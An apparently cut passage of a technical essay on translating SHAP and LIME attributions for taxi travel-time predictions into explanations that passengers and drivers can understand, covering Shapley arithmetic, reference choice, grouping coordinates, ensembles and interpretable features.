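# Turning feature attributions into explanations that drivers and passengers can understand

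## What an attribution vector says, and why a passenger cannot use it

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a statistical model, such as the predicted travel time of one taxi trip. They assign each of the model's inputs, or features, a number for how much it raised or lowered the prediction. These numbers are called contributions, and the list of them is an attribution vector. Contributions have the same unit as the prediction, so those for a travel time are in seconds or minutes. Engineers and researchers use attribution vectors to check whether a model responds sensibly to its inputs, but the vectors are of little use to drivers and passengers, whose plans depend on the prediction.

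In *An Explainable Stacked Ensemble Model for Static Route-Free Estimation*, Schleibaum, Müller and Sester (2022) used two standard attribution methods to explain a model's predictions of taxi travel times. They noted that the explanations were vectors of values, which taxi drivers and passengers would still find hard to understand. They suggested that later work translate the vectors into a friendlier form. For instance, if the drop-off is close to the main train station, a program could link the location's effect on the travel time to the station.

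Their model predicts how long a trip will take before it starts and without choosing a route, which lets a dispatcher compare many possible schedules quickly. It therefore has no information about turns or about accidents that happen on the way. Its inputs are the pick-up and drop-off coordinates, the 50-metre grid squares containing those two points, the month, the week, the weekday, the time of day in five-minute steps, the temperature, and the straight-line distance. A small neural network combines estimates from three different types of model. Trained on New York taxi trips from 2015, the combined model was off by 169 seconds on average for trips from 2016.

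Schleibaum and colleagues formally define an explanation as a vector with one real number per input. On one trip, the number for distance was about −575 seconds, most likely because the trip was short. They also give an example of a sentence that such a number could support: "The hour (8:00 am) increases the estimated trip duration by 25 seconds." A passenger can at least read this sentence, but how the method calculates its numbers determines what the 25 seconds are measured from and what a passenger may conclude from them.

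### How Shapley values divide a prediction

The usual method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced. It starts from a base value, the prediction one would make without knowing any of the inputs. In practice this is usually the model's average over a background set of cases, such as a sample of past trips. The contributions then account for the whole gap between the base value and the actual prediction:

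$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_M$$

Here $f(x)$ is the prediction for the case $x$, $\phi_0$ is the base value, and $\phi_1$ to $\phi_M$ are the contributions of the $M$ inputs. This property is additivity; Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy.

Many different lists of numbers would add up correctly, so the method needs a rule for choosing one. It reveals the inputs one at a time and records how much the expected prediction changes at each step. When inputs interact, these changes depend on the order in which the inputs are revealed, so the method averages them over all orders. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out this rule in 1953 to divide a payoff fairly among players who earn it together.

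*GeoShapley* (Li, 2023), a paper on models that use location, gives a small example with three players. Alone, A earns 5, B earns 10 and C earns 100. A and B together earn 5, A and C earn 120, B and C earn 140, and all three earn 150. The players can join in six orders. In two of these, A comes first and adds 5. In two others, A comes last and adds 10, because B and C already earn 140 without A. In the fifth, A joins when only B is there and the total falls from 10 to 5, so A adds −5. In the sixth, A joins when only C is there and adds 20. A's Shapley value is the average over the six orders, 7.5. Calculated the same way, B's value is 20 and C's is 122.5, and the three values add up to 150.

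In a prediction the inputs take the place of the players. Let $F$ be the set of all inputs, and let $v(S)$ be the expected prediction when only the inputs in the set $S$ are known. The contribution of input $i$ is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in the expected prediction when input $i$ joins the inputs in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only additive assignment that meets two conditions: an absent input gets zero, and an input's contribution never falls when a change to the model makes that input count for more.

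Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP fills each gap with values from the background set and averages the results. The number of subsets doubles with each added input, from 256 for eight inputs to 32,768 for fifteen, so programs usually approximate the sum or exploit the structure of a particular type of model.

The other method that Schleibaum and colleagues used is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on them, and gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. It then fits a simple model to the results, typically a linear one with a cap on the number of inputs, and presents that model's weights as the explanation. These weights approximate the original model's behaviour near one case, but the fitting does not force them to add up to the prediction.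 Lundberg and Lee put this down to LIME's rule-of-thumb choices for weighting the copies and penalising complexity, and derived other choices under which the same kind of regression returns Shapley values. Additivity helps anyone who writes explanations from the numbers, because they can leave out some contributions and still state exactly how many seconds the omitted ones add up to.

### An invented trip

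From here on, I use the following invented trip as the example. Its inputs are a shortened version of the taxi model's. The base value is 840 seconds (14 minutes), and the model predicts 1,260 seconds (21 minutes).

| Input | Contribution (seconds) | Running total (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | | 840 |
| Distance | +210 | 1,050 |
| Time of day | +95 | 1,145 |
| Drop-off latitude | +70 | 1,215 |
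| Drop-off longitude | +45 | 1,260 |
| Pick-up latitude | −20 | 1,240 |
| Pick-up longitude | +5 | 1,245 |
| Weekday | +20 | 1,265 |
| Temperature | −5 | 1,260 |

The contributions sum to +420, the gap between 840 and 1,260. The order of the rows has no meaning because each contribution is an average over all the orders in which the inputs can be added. In a linear model, under the usual assumption that the inputs are independent, an input's contribution is its weight times its distance from its average. For example, if the model adds a tenth of a second per metre, the distance contribution for a trip 2,100 metres longer than average is +210.

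Current travel-time models come with similar numbers. *Beyond Heuristics and Commercial Navigation* (2026), a paper on predicting ambulance travel times, reports an average absolute SHAP value of 7.8 minutes for the area where the trip starts, 7.3 for the area where it ends, 2.1 for the priority of the call and 1.1 for the hour. These values help the model's developers confirm that geography dominates the prediction, as it should.

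### What defeats a lay reader

Latitude is the most obvious obstacle. Hardly anyone can picture a ride that takes 70 seconds longer because of its latitude, and the split between +70 for latitude and +45 for longitude depends on how the map's axes are oriented. If the coordinates ran along the city's avenues instead of north and east, the two numbers would generally change even though the drop-off stayed in the same place. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that an explanation may need different inputs from the ones the model uses. Schleibaum and colleagues ran into this problem with pick-up locations. They expected the contributions of the pick-up location to separate trips that began in the centre from trips that began outside it, but the separation was unclear because several correlated inputs encoded the same place. One remedy is to treat latitude and longitude as a single joint player in the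 Shapley calculation.

This problem is less severe in some travel-time models. *Travel Time Prediction from Sparse Open Data* (Boeing and Zhou, 2026) predicts driving times in Los Angeles from the time the route would take at the speed limit and counts of features such as traffic signals, stop signs and left turns. Drivers already understand features like these. However, these inputs require a route, and the taxi model is designed to work without one.

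Even a passenger who understands the names of the inputs may not know what the +95 seconds for time of day is measured against. It is relative to the base value, an average over background trips at every hour, including the early morning, when the streets are empty. The vector doesn't include this information, and a commuter who takes the same taxi every day at eight is more likely to compare today's ride with yesterday's. Compared with other rush-hour trips, the +95 could shrink to nothing or turn negative. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) include "Compared to what?" among the questions that define an attribution. They cite work on a related method in which two common reference points could give most inputs opposite signs for the same model and the same case. They consider this behaviour correct because each reference corresponds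 to a different question. The fault, in their view, is failing to state which reference was used.

Eight numbers are also a lot to take in on a phone at the kerb, and the full set of inputs in the taxi paper would give up to fourteen. In the invented trip, the four smallest contributions (−20, +5, +20 and −5) cancel out, so half of the list makes no difference to the total. The small numbers also make the prediction look more precise than it is. The five seconds for temperature describes the model's output exactly, but a model of this type misses the real travel time by almost three minutes on average. Ribeiro and colleagues thought that laypeople would be more comfortable with a small number of weighted inputs. The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a supporting study, in which longer explanations worsened response times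 and satisfaction.

The hardest obstacle to notice is that the numbers look like causes. A passenger who sees "Time of day: +95 seconds" may conclude that leaving at a quieter hour would save a minute and a half. This kind of reading assumes that changing an input would change the prediction by the size of its contribution. Sarpong and Commey list it among several interpretations that have appeared in published papers but that no standard attribution method supports without further assumptions.

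A small example shows how much a feature's contribution can differ from the effect of changing that feature. Suppose a model predicts 600 seconds for every trip and adds 200 only if the trip falls in the rush hour and ends in the city centre. Half of the background trips fall in the rush hour, half end in the centre, and the two are unrelated, so the base value is 650. For a rush-hour trip to the centre, the model predicts 800. The Shapley formula splits the extra 150 evenly, 75 for the hour and 75 for the place, yet moving that trip to a quiet hour would lower the prediction by 200. For a rush-hour trip to the suburbs, the model predicts 600, and the hour still gets a contribution of +25, although changing the hour would not change the prediction.

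Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) state in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that SHAP values track what happens to the prediction when an input changes only if the model is additive, meaning that it is a sum of separate functions with one input each. In their heart-disease example, the SHAP values for age rise from younger to older patients, but the prediction for one patient falls as age goes up and everything else stays fixed. Few accurate models are additive, and a user cannot tell from the vector whether a given model is. Günther and colleagues therefore want the provider of an explanation to state which conclusions it supports. That seems right for taxis too, especially because people rarely notice for themselves when an explanation doesn't support a conclusion. In interviews by Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*,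 lay readers generally read correctly what an explanation stated, but often made up an answer when they wanted something it left out.

### The model and the road

An attribution vector can correctly describe how the model would respond without describing conditions on the road. The +210 seconds for distance reflect how the prediction varies with the straight-line distance between two points. If a bridge closes and every car has to take a detour, the vector for a given trip stays the same, because the model has no input for bridges.

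Small choices engineers make about how to represent the data can also change the numbers. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that grouping a value such as age into ranges can make it appear more or less important than it did as a raw value. If the engineers of a travel-time model recorded departure time by the hour instead of in five-minute steps, the +95 might change even though the traffic was the same.

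Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same division in how the Shapley formula treats an "unknown" input. The interventional version fills it in with background values regardless of the known inputs, while the observational version uses values that typically occur with them. When they trained a mortality model without body mass index as an input, the interventional version gave body mass index no credit, but the observational version gave it some because it correlates with inputs the model did use.

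Which version is better depends on the question. With a loan model, applicants who changed the inputs ranked highest by the interventional values lowered their predicted risk much more than those who followed the observational values. With simulated drug responses, where 40 of 1,000 genes affected the response, the observational values recovered more of the 40. A passenger who wonders why the app shows 21 minutes is asking about the model, so the interventional version fits that question better.

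In either version, an input's contribution need not reflect a causal effect in the world. The −5 for temperature in the invented trip, for example, could come from lighter traffic in the summer holidays rather than from the weather. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives an example in which an input receives a negative contribution although it has no effect on the quantity of interest. The two are connected only through a third variable that both influence. The paper addresses this by adding causal knowledge to the calculation, and Sarpong and Commey likewise hold that a causal interpretation needs a separate causal model.

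In the sentence about 8:00 am, the word "estimated" limits the claim to the model. Without it, the sentence would be a claim about New York traffic, which the attribution vector could not support.

### From the vector to a statement

For the invented trip, a usable result might read: "We estimate 21 minutes, 7 more than for an average trip: about 3½ for the distance, 2 for a drop-off near the main station and 1½ for the time of day." Producing it takes several steps, and their order matters. First, someone has to choose the comparison, because every number depends on it. They then decide which inputs to combine, so that the passenger reads about a place and not a latitude. Next, a program can look for a landmark, a named place that the reader is likely to know. The sentences can then come from a template, which is a fixed pattern with gaps for the numbers, or from a language model. Someone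 must also check the sentences for faithfulness, which means that they agree with the vector. It is worth asking readers what they make of the result only after that check.

What to ask passengers depends on which of three aims the explanation has. The first is understanding, which means the passenger can say correctly what raised the estimate, or whether a shorter trip would lower it. The second is satisfaction, which means the passenger finds the text clear and likes having it. The third is appropriate reliance, which means the passenger follows the prediction when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Someone with a train to catch may fully understand the sentence about the 21 minutes and be pleased with it, but should still ignore it on the day the bridge is closed.

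Researchers who measure these aims separately find that results on one don't always match results on another. In *Making SHAP Rap*, Chromik asked 16 people how well they understood a loan model and also gave them a quiz on its predictions, in which six did worse than random guessing. Trust is a poor substitute for any of the three. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports that, for visual explanations of biased models, trust was lower where comprehension was higher. A good explanation of a biased model should lower trust, so a survey that counted trust as success would score that explanation as a failure.

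## Choosing the comparison and combining the inputs

A passenger who asks why a ride will take 21 minutes usually has another ride in mind, perhaps yesterday's or the same one late at night. A driver whose app recommends an area for the next fare wants to know how it is better than the one nearby. These questions need different background sets. Whoever writes the explanations should also decide which inputs to combine before the calculation, since combining them first can give different numbers from adding up their contributions afterwards.

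### One prediction, several comparisons

The role of the background set is easiest to see when it contains a single case, which is how Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, analyse it. For a taxi, that case is one other trip. SHAP swaps values between the two trips and divides the difference between their predictions among the inputs. With a background set of $N$ trips, the interventional version of SHAP gives each input the average of its contributions against the individual trips:

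$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\phi_i(x, r_n)$$

Here $\phi_i(x, r_n)$ is the contribution of input $i$ when the background trip $r_n$ is the only reference. The +95 seconds for time of day in the invented trip is an average of such contributions. If the trip leaves at 8 am, time of day might contribute several minutes relative to a background trip at 3 am, but it contributes exactly zero relative to another trip at 8 am, because swapping equal values cannot change a prediction.

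The next table shows four explanations of the same estimate, 1,260 seconds. The trip and the figures are invented, but each row adds up to 1,260.

| Passenger's question | Background set | Base value | Time of day | All other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why longer than an average trip? | A sample of past trips | 840 | +95 | +325 |
| Why longer than other trips at 8 am? | Past trips that left at 8 am | 930 | 0 | +330 |
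| Why longer than this trip at 3 am? | This trip with its time changed to 3 am | 960 | +300 | 0 |
| Why longer than my usual ride? | The passenger's earlier 8 am rides between the same two addresses | 1,245 | 0 | +15 |

In the 3 am comparison, only one input differs between the two trips, so its contribution equals the change in the prediction. This contribution can therefore be read as a what-if answer, which contributions usually can't, and an app could truthfully tell the passenger that its estimate for 3 am is five minutes shorter. The wording has to match the reference, though. "This trip at 3 am" is accurate because the reference keeps the morning's temperature. If the app said "this trip last night", the reference would need the night's temperature as well, and temperature would then account for part of the 300 seconds.

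The comparison in the last row is probably closest to what a commuter means by "slower than usual", but it is the least informative. Only the weekday and the temperature can differ, and they account for 15 seconds. The model doesn't account for roadworks or a closed bridge, so even if roadworks have doubled the length of the ride, the app can only tell the passenger that the predicted ride is normal.

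For the driver, the reference is the other area. Suppose a model predicts earnings of $31 an hour at the airport and $26 at the main station. With the station as the reference, the contributions add up to the $5 difference, for instance +$8 for longer fares and −$3 for a longer queue. Explaining each area against the average and subtracting one attribution vector from the other would also give a total of $5, but the individual contributions could be misleading.

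For example, the small rush-hour model from the previous section predicts 600 seconds and adds 200 only for rush-hour trips to the centre. If a rush-hour trip and a quiet-hour trip both go to the centre, they differ only in the hour, so a direct comparison attributes all 200 seconds to the hour. Compared with the average, the rush-hour trip gets +75 seconds for the hour and +75 for the place, while the quiet-hour trip gets −75 and +25. Subtracting the quiet-hour trip's attributions from the rush-hour trip's gives 150 seconds for the hour and 50 for the place, even though both trips end in the same place.

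A background set can also make an influential input look unimportant. In an example from Merrick and Taly, a moving company's model recommends an applicant only if he is male and a good lifter. Nine in ten applicants are men, and half are good lifters. A man who lifts well scores 1. Compared with the pool of applicants, being male contributes 0.05 to his score and lifting contributes 0.45. Compared with a background in which all four combinations are equally common, each contributes 0.375. The model treats the two inputs alike in both cases, but being male contributes little in the first because most applicants are men. Similarly, most New York taxi pick-ups are in Manhattan, so a Manhattan pick-up will tend to get a small contribution even if the model depends heavily on location.

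EU law bears on some of these questions. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that people must be able to understand which of their personal data were used in an automated decision, and how, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Giving them the algorithm is not enough, and it may be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. The duty applies to automated decisions under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes in *ecj on scoring* (2025), so it probably doesn't cover a plain travel-time estimate. Drivers have a more direct claim under the Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It requires platforms to disclose the main parameters, and their relative importance, of automated systems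 that affect matters such as assignments and pay, and to explain individual decisions in plain language. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, and all but four missed the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*.

### Picking the background trips

Even when the question is clear, someone has to choose which trips to compare against. Li lists the options as all the data, a random sample, a few representative cases or a single reference. A single reference takes the least computation, because the model runs only once for each subset of inputs. It suits a question about one specific alternative, such as "Why longer than at 3 am?", much better than it suits "Why longer than an average trip?" *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley methods, notes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference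 point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attribution.

In taxi data, zeros and averages can be unrealistic values to compare a trip with. A latitude and longitude of zero lie in the Atlantic off West Africa. The mean of 11 pm and 1 am on a 24-hour clock is noon, and the mean of many drop-off points can lie in a river. Drawing values evenly from the whole possible range is no better, since Merrick and Taly found that this can include so many cases from irrelevant regions that it masks the patterns of interest. For example, a rectangle around Manhattan includes a large stretch of the Hudson, where Schleibaum and colleagues found and removed some erroneously recorded trips.

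A random sample of real trips avoids these absurdities, but the explanation then depends partly on which trips are drawn. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, using data on income, credit and diabetes. For each combination of data and model, they drew 100 background cases, the number common in the software's own tutorials, and repeated the draw until they had five sets. The most important inputs often changed from one draw to the next, although the model and the case stayed the same. For one loan that the model refused with high confidence, the top three reasons were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, but savings, checking account and credit history in the second.

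Part of this variation arises because SHAP, when there are many inputs, also samples the subsets it evaluates. Hwang and colleagues could not fully control that sampling, so they do not attribute all the variation to the background. A taxi model with five or six groups of inputs avoids the sampling of subsets because a program can evaluate every one, but the choice of background still affects its explanations. Hwang and colleagues cite a study in which explanations became more stable as the background grew from 100 to 1,000 cases, but that increase also requires about ten times as many model runs. In one of their own setups, with 100 background cases, 9,000 explanations took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or nearly ten seconds each, which a passenger at the kerb would notice.

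Replacing the sample with a few cluster averages made the results steadier, but they could differ sharply from those for the full data. A program could instead use the same sample for everyone, so that a passenger who refreshes the app sees the same reason, but this hides the uncertainty without reducing it. It therefore makes sense to check the ranking of reasons on several samples beforehand, and to avoid calling one reason bigger than another if their order keeps changing. The confidence intervals that Merrick and Taly derive from the individual comparisons serve the same purpose.

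The choice of comparison can also be abused. *RelShap* (2026), a paper on consistent Shapley explanations, cites work in which manipulated background data substantially distorted SHAP's results. A taxi company that wanted to play down the effect of rush hour could compare rush-hour trips only with each other. The time of day would then nearly disappear from the explanation, even though every number would be correct. Passengers could notice this only if the explanation included which trips were used for comparison.

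### Location as one player

The passenger still needs a single contribution for the place instead of separate ones for latitude and longitude. We can either add the two contributions or treat the coordinates as a joint player, so that SHAP always includes or omits them together. The results can differ, as in a small game whose players are the latitude $u$, the longitude $v$ and the hour $h$. The table gives the change in the expected travel time when the model receives only the inputs listed.

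| Known inputs | Change in expected travel time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| $u$ | 0 |
| $v$ | 0 |
| $h$ | 60 |
| $u, v$ | 120 |
| $u, h$ | 60 |
| $v, h$ | 60 |
| $u, v, h$ | 240 |

A single coordinate is worthless here, because a latitude without a longitude describes a line across the whole city. Together they identify a slow part of town. If the three inputs are separate players, they can join in six orders:

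| Order | $u$ adds | $v$ adds | $h$ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u, v, h$ | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| $v, u, h$ | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| $u, h, v$ | 0 | 180 | 60 |
| $v, h, u$ | 180 | 0 | 60 |
| $h, u, v$ | 0 | 180 | 60 |
| $h, v, u$ | 180 | 0 | 60 |
| Average | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Adding the coordinates' separate attributions gives location 160 seconds and leaves 80 for the hour. If the coordinates are instead treated as a joint player, location can only come before or after the hour. If location comes first, it adds 120 seconds and the hour adds another 120. If the hour comes first, it adds 60 and location adds 180. Averaging over the two orders gives 150 seconds for location and 90 for the hour.

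Both calculations account for all 240 seconds, but they differ by 10 seconds in how much they attribute to location. The hour alone accounts for 60 seconds and the pair of coordinates for 120. The remaining 60 come from an interaction and appear only when the model has all three inputs, as they would if this part of town were especially slow in the rush hour. Shapley's rule divides such a surplus equally among the players that produce it. If the coordinates are separate players, each of the three inputs gets 20 seconds of the surplus, so location gets 40. If they are combined into one player, location and hour get 30 each. Adding the separate values therefore gives location 10 more seconds only because the engineers described it with two numbers.

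Li uses the general formula for a joint player, which Harris and colleagues had developed. For a model with $p$ inputs, of which $g$ describe the location, the contribution of the location is

$$\phi_{GEO} = \sum_{S} \frac{s!\,(p-s-g)!}{(p-g+1)!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup GEO) - f(S)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over all sets $S$ of the other inputs, $s$ is the number of inputs in the set, and $f$ is the expected prediction when the values of the inputs in that set are known. In the small game, $p$ is 3 and $g$ is 2, so both weights are one half and the result is $(120 + 180)/2 = 150$. Li argues that treating coordinates as separate players violates the theoretical properties of the Shapley value. That seems too strong for this game, where the separate values satisfy Shapley's conditions for three players. But a passenger sees only two players, the place and the time. Li's method, GeoShapley, also separates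 the effect of location from its interactions with other inputs, which is useful for describing places.

Joint players reduce computation. Putting the eight inputs of the invented trip into five groups leaves only 32 subsets to evaluate. Joint players also keep coordinates together when SHAP fills gaps with background values. If SHAP replaces a latitude but keeps the longitude, the new point may lie in water or outside the city, and the model must then make a prediction for a trip unlike any in its training data. *RelShap* warns that such fillings can create unrealistic combinations, which make the replacement hard to interpret.

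Distance is a harder case because the taxi model calculates it from the four coordinates. If SHAP replaces the pick-up point but leaves the distance unchanged, the resulting trip is geometrically impossible. Treating distance and both locations as a single player would solve this, but the passenger would then learn only that "the journey" adds about five minutes. Distance is the reason people understand most easily, so I think it should stay separate, even though the calculation will then include some impossible trips.

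### When simple addition is enough

Adding up separate contributions is much easier and often good enough. The small game suggests a general rule for when it is. If a surplus arises only when $k$ inputs from a group and $m$ players outside it come together, addition gives the group a share of $k/(k+m)$, while treating the group as a joint player gives it $1/(1+m)$. The two shares are equal if only one input from the group takes part ($k=1$) or if no outside player does ($m=0$). Addition is therefore exact for an additive model and for one in which the group's inputs interact only with each other. It is inaccurate when several inputs from the group interact jointly with something outside it.

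The error from adding attributions grows with the number of inputs that encode the same thing. Schleibaum and colleagues describe each location with two coordinates and two grid indices. If all four inputs take part in a 60-second interaction with the hour, adding their attributions gives the location 48 seconds, whereas treating them as one joint player gives it 30.

For the invented trip, suppose that the joint calculation gives the values in the last column:

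| Group | Sum of separate contributions (seconds) | Contribution as a joint player (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | +210 | +210 |
| Time and weekday | +115 | +120 |
| Drop-off | +115 | +110 |
| Pick-up | −15 | −15 |
| Temperature | −5 | −5 |
| Total | +420 | +420 |

Compared with addition, the joint calculation moves five seconds from the drop-off to the time of day. An interaction of 30 seconds between the time of day and the two drop-off coordinates would have this effect, since the drop-off's share of it falls from 20 seconds to 15. A passenger who sees times rounded to the half-minute won't notice the change. A developer can check whether such a small difference is typical by calculating both versions for a few hundred trips. If they rarely differ by more than the rounding, the app can use addition. The joint values also put the time of day ten seconds ahead of the drop-off, whereas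 addition gives a tie. Another background sample could easily erase that lead, so the text should present the two as about equal.

Time and weekday are best combined into one contribution because people think of them together. In the New York data, trips take longer around 8 am on working days, but the weekend has no morning peak. For a Sunday trip at 8 am, separate contributions might show the hour adding time and the weekday subtracting it. An engineer can make sense of both numbers, but they would puzzle a passenger who knows only that it is Sunday morning and the streets are quiet. A combined contribution avoids this confusion and omits nothing the passenger would use.

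*Beyond Heuristics and Commercial Navigation*, the ambulance study from October 2026, had to combine far more numbers. Its model receives the origin and destination in one-hot form, with a column for every area. The column for the actual area contains a 1 and the others contain a 0. The columns containing a 0 can also receive contributions, because the background includes trips that start in those areas. For their SHAP analysis, the researchers aggregated the contributions of all the origin columns into a single value and did the same for the destination, which in practice means adding them up. The addition has to come before taking absolute values so that positive and negative contributions within one trip can cancel out.

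Adding the attributions of one-hot origin columns overcounts about as much as adding those of a latitude and a longitude, despite the larger number of columns. When a trip is compared with any single background trip, at most two origin columns differ, the ones for the two trips' origin areas. The other columns have the same values in both trips, so their attributions are zero.

The researchers also checked the importance of each input by shuffling its values across trips and recording how much the average error rose from the original 4.7 minutes. They shuffled all the columns of an area feature together. The error rose by 14.6 minutes for the origin, 14.4 for the destination, 1.2 for the priority of the call, 0.4 for the hour and 0.1 for the weekday, the same ranking as with SHAP. Shuffling origins and destinations independently creates pairs that no ambulance would drive, so the researchers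 also shuffled the pairs intact, and location still mattered most. An explanation that treats the pair as one player might be best for a dispatcher who thinks in routes.

### Models made of several models

Schleibaum and colleagues needed a different kind of combination because their final estimate comes from a small neural network that combines the estimates of a random forest, a set of boosted decision trees (XGBoost) and a larger neural network. Applying SHAP or LIME to the final network shows how much each of the three estimates mattered, but not how much distance or time did. Applying either method to the three models gives three attribution vectors for the same trip. They propose three ways of joining the two levels, all of which first scale the three models' weights to sum to one.

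"Adding a Dimension" shows the vectors of all three models side by side, with each model's weight. An engineer can see whether the models differ on an input or whether one has learned something odd. But the reader gets three times as many numbers, and Schleibaum and colleagues expect the display to become confusing with more models.

"Basic Join" multiplies an input's contribution in each model by that model's weight and adds the products. Suppose the time of day contributes +60 seconds in the forest, +90 in XGBoost and +120 in the network, and the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The joined contribution is $12 + 27 + 60 = 99$ seconds. This produces one number per input, as the passenger needs, but hides any disagreement between the models.

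"Diversifying" first takes up to a set amount of weight from each model with a below-average weight, here less than a third, and gives it to the models above the average. Schleibaum and colleagues set that amount to 0.5, so the below-average models lose all their weight. In the example, the forest and XGBoost drop to zero, and the time of day gets the network's +120. The user has to choose the amount, which makes the method harder to apply, and it is difficult to see what the resulting number means.

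Schleibaum and colleagues compared all three methods with a baseline that treats the whole ensemble as one function. This function takes the basic inputs, derives the grid indices from the coordinates, runs all four models and returns the final estimate. They applied SHAP or LIME directly to it. They tested the methods on four contrasts, such as night against rush hour and short against long distances, with ten trips on each side. Every method that returned a single vector still showed the expected difference between night and rush hour. But the basic join differed from the baseline more than they had expected, which they attributed partly to correlated inputs such as latitude and longitude. The basic join made large values larger with LIME and tended to shrink values with SHAP. Diversifying had the same effects, but slightly stronger.

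They did not show the results to drivers or passengers, and they acknowledge that such small differences between explanations are hard to judge. For an app, the baseline still seems the natural choice. It explains the number on the screen, and with SHAP its contributions add up to that number. The joined vectors are not guaranteed to do so, because the final network does not simply average the three estimates.

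Simplifying the final step would remove the conflict with little loss of accuracy. Besides the neural network, Schleibaum and colleagues tried a linear regression for combining the three estimates. The Shapley values for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the individual models' Shapley values. With a linear combination, the basic join is therefore exact, provided that it uses the regression's coefficients as weights and the same background set for every model. The linear version was off by 172 seconds on average in New York, compared with 169 for the neural network. Using the best single model instead of the ensemble would raise the error to 178 seconds. The linear version allows an explanation that is both short and exact with three seconds of extra error, although a company that can run the baseline doesn't need to accept that error.

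### Inputs that readers can use

Good arithmetic does not help readers who cannot understand the inputs. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) report that confusion about the inputs was a major obstacle to using machine learning models in all five fields where they had experience: child welfare, online education, computer security, surgery and satellite monitoring. The child-welfare model was a simple regression with more than 400 inputs, all chosen by people and written in ordinary language. The social workers who used it were confused mostly by the inputs, and much less by the type of model or explanation.

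Zytek and colleagues therefore divide "interpretable" into several properties. A readable input uses no unfamiliar codes. A human-worded input is phrased as its users would phrase it. An understandable input refers to something real that people can reason about, which rules out the logarithm of the humidity. A meaningful input is one that users have reason to connect with the outcome. An input can lack one of these properties and still have others. "Role of child is sibling is FALSE" is readable, but people wouldn't phrase it that way. One expert understood what an input meant when it said both parents' dates of birth were missing, but could not see why this should lower a child's risk.

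The taxi model's inputs also fail as explanations in different ways. Time is coded in five-minute slots, so 8 am is slot 96 if the count starts from zero at midnight, and a program only has to convert the slot back to a clock time. Grid indices can't be made understandable as separate reasons and have to be combined into a location. Temperature is easy to understand, but a passenger may not see why a warm day would shorten a ride. Schleibaum and colleagues suggest that anyone who cares mainly about explanations might drop temperature or the month from the model. A less drastic option is to keep them in the model and group their small contributions under "other factors", which keeps the total correct.

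Zytek and colleagues also recommend ranges that mean something to the reader, such as "toddler" and "teenager" instead of equal intervals of age. For a taxi, the equivalent would be "rush hour". It is safer to apply such labels after the calculation, because changing the model's inputs can change the contributions. The researchers also suggest merging several measurements into a familiar concept, as course designers do when they combine hours of video watched and homework attempted into "participation". For travel times, calling the group of time and weekday "traffic" could mislead readers, because the model has no information about today's traffic. "Usual traffic at this hour" is more accurate, but it still assumes that traffic is the reason why trips at this hour take longer. The attribution vector supports the label "time and day" without that assumption.

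Combining inputs does not always improve an explanation. Child-welfare workers had too much data and could benefit from totals, such as a single count of earlier referrals. But surgeons found a patient's full pulse curve more useful than its average, and security analysts preferred the original logs to any of the inputs calculated from them. The difference seems to depend on what people already know how to read. An experienced driver might likewise want to see the drop-off and the time of day separately, or a map of slow areas, while a passenger wants one short reason.

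There is little evidence about passengers, however. Zytek and colleagues worked mostly with professionals who make decisions in their own field, which describes taxi drivers better than their passengers. They distinguish these professionals from people who are only affected by a prediction and often know neither the field nor the model. Of the 106 papers they found that mention interpretable features, only 30 offered any kind of definition, and only one measured interpretability with users, by asking 35 people recruited online to calculate the value of an input from its definition. Passengers don't face that task, since they only have to recognise the place a latitude belongs to.

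## Linking a location effect to a nearby landmark

In the invented trip, the drop-off, treated as a joint player, adds 110 seconds to the estimate. A passenger can picture "about two minutes for a drop-off near the main station" much more easily than a pair of coordinates. But the taxi model receives only coordinates and grid cells, so the person writing the explanation has to add the station. Before doing so, they should find out how much of the 110 seconds comes from the place itself, pick a landmark that passengers will recognise, and check whether the estimates change around it.

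### Separating the place from the time of day

The streets around a drop-off may be slow mainly in the rush hour. The joint-player calculation then divides the extra time between the drop-off and the time of day, and a reader of the 110 seconds can't tell how much of it would remain at noon. Li's GeoShapley keeps such interactions separate by splitting a prediction into four parts:

$$\hat{y} = \phi_0 + \phi_{GEO} + \sum_j \phi_j + \sum_j \phi_{(GEO,j)}$$

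Here $\phi_0$ is the base value, $\phi_{GEO}$ is the effect of location alone, $\phi_j$ is the effect of another input $j$ regardless of location, and $\phi_{(GEO,j)}$ is the interaction between location and that input. The interaction rests on this difference:

$$\Delta_j = \bigl[f(S \cup \{GEO, j\}) - f(S \cup \{j\})\bigr] - \bigl[f(S \cup \{GEO\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

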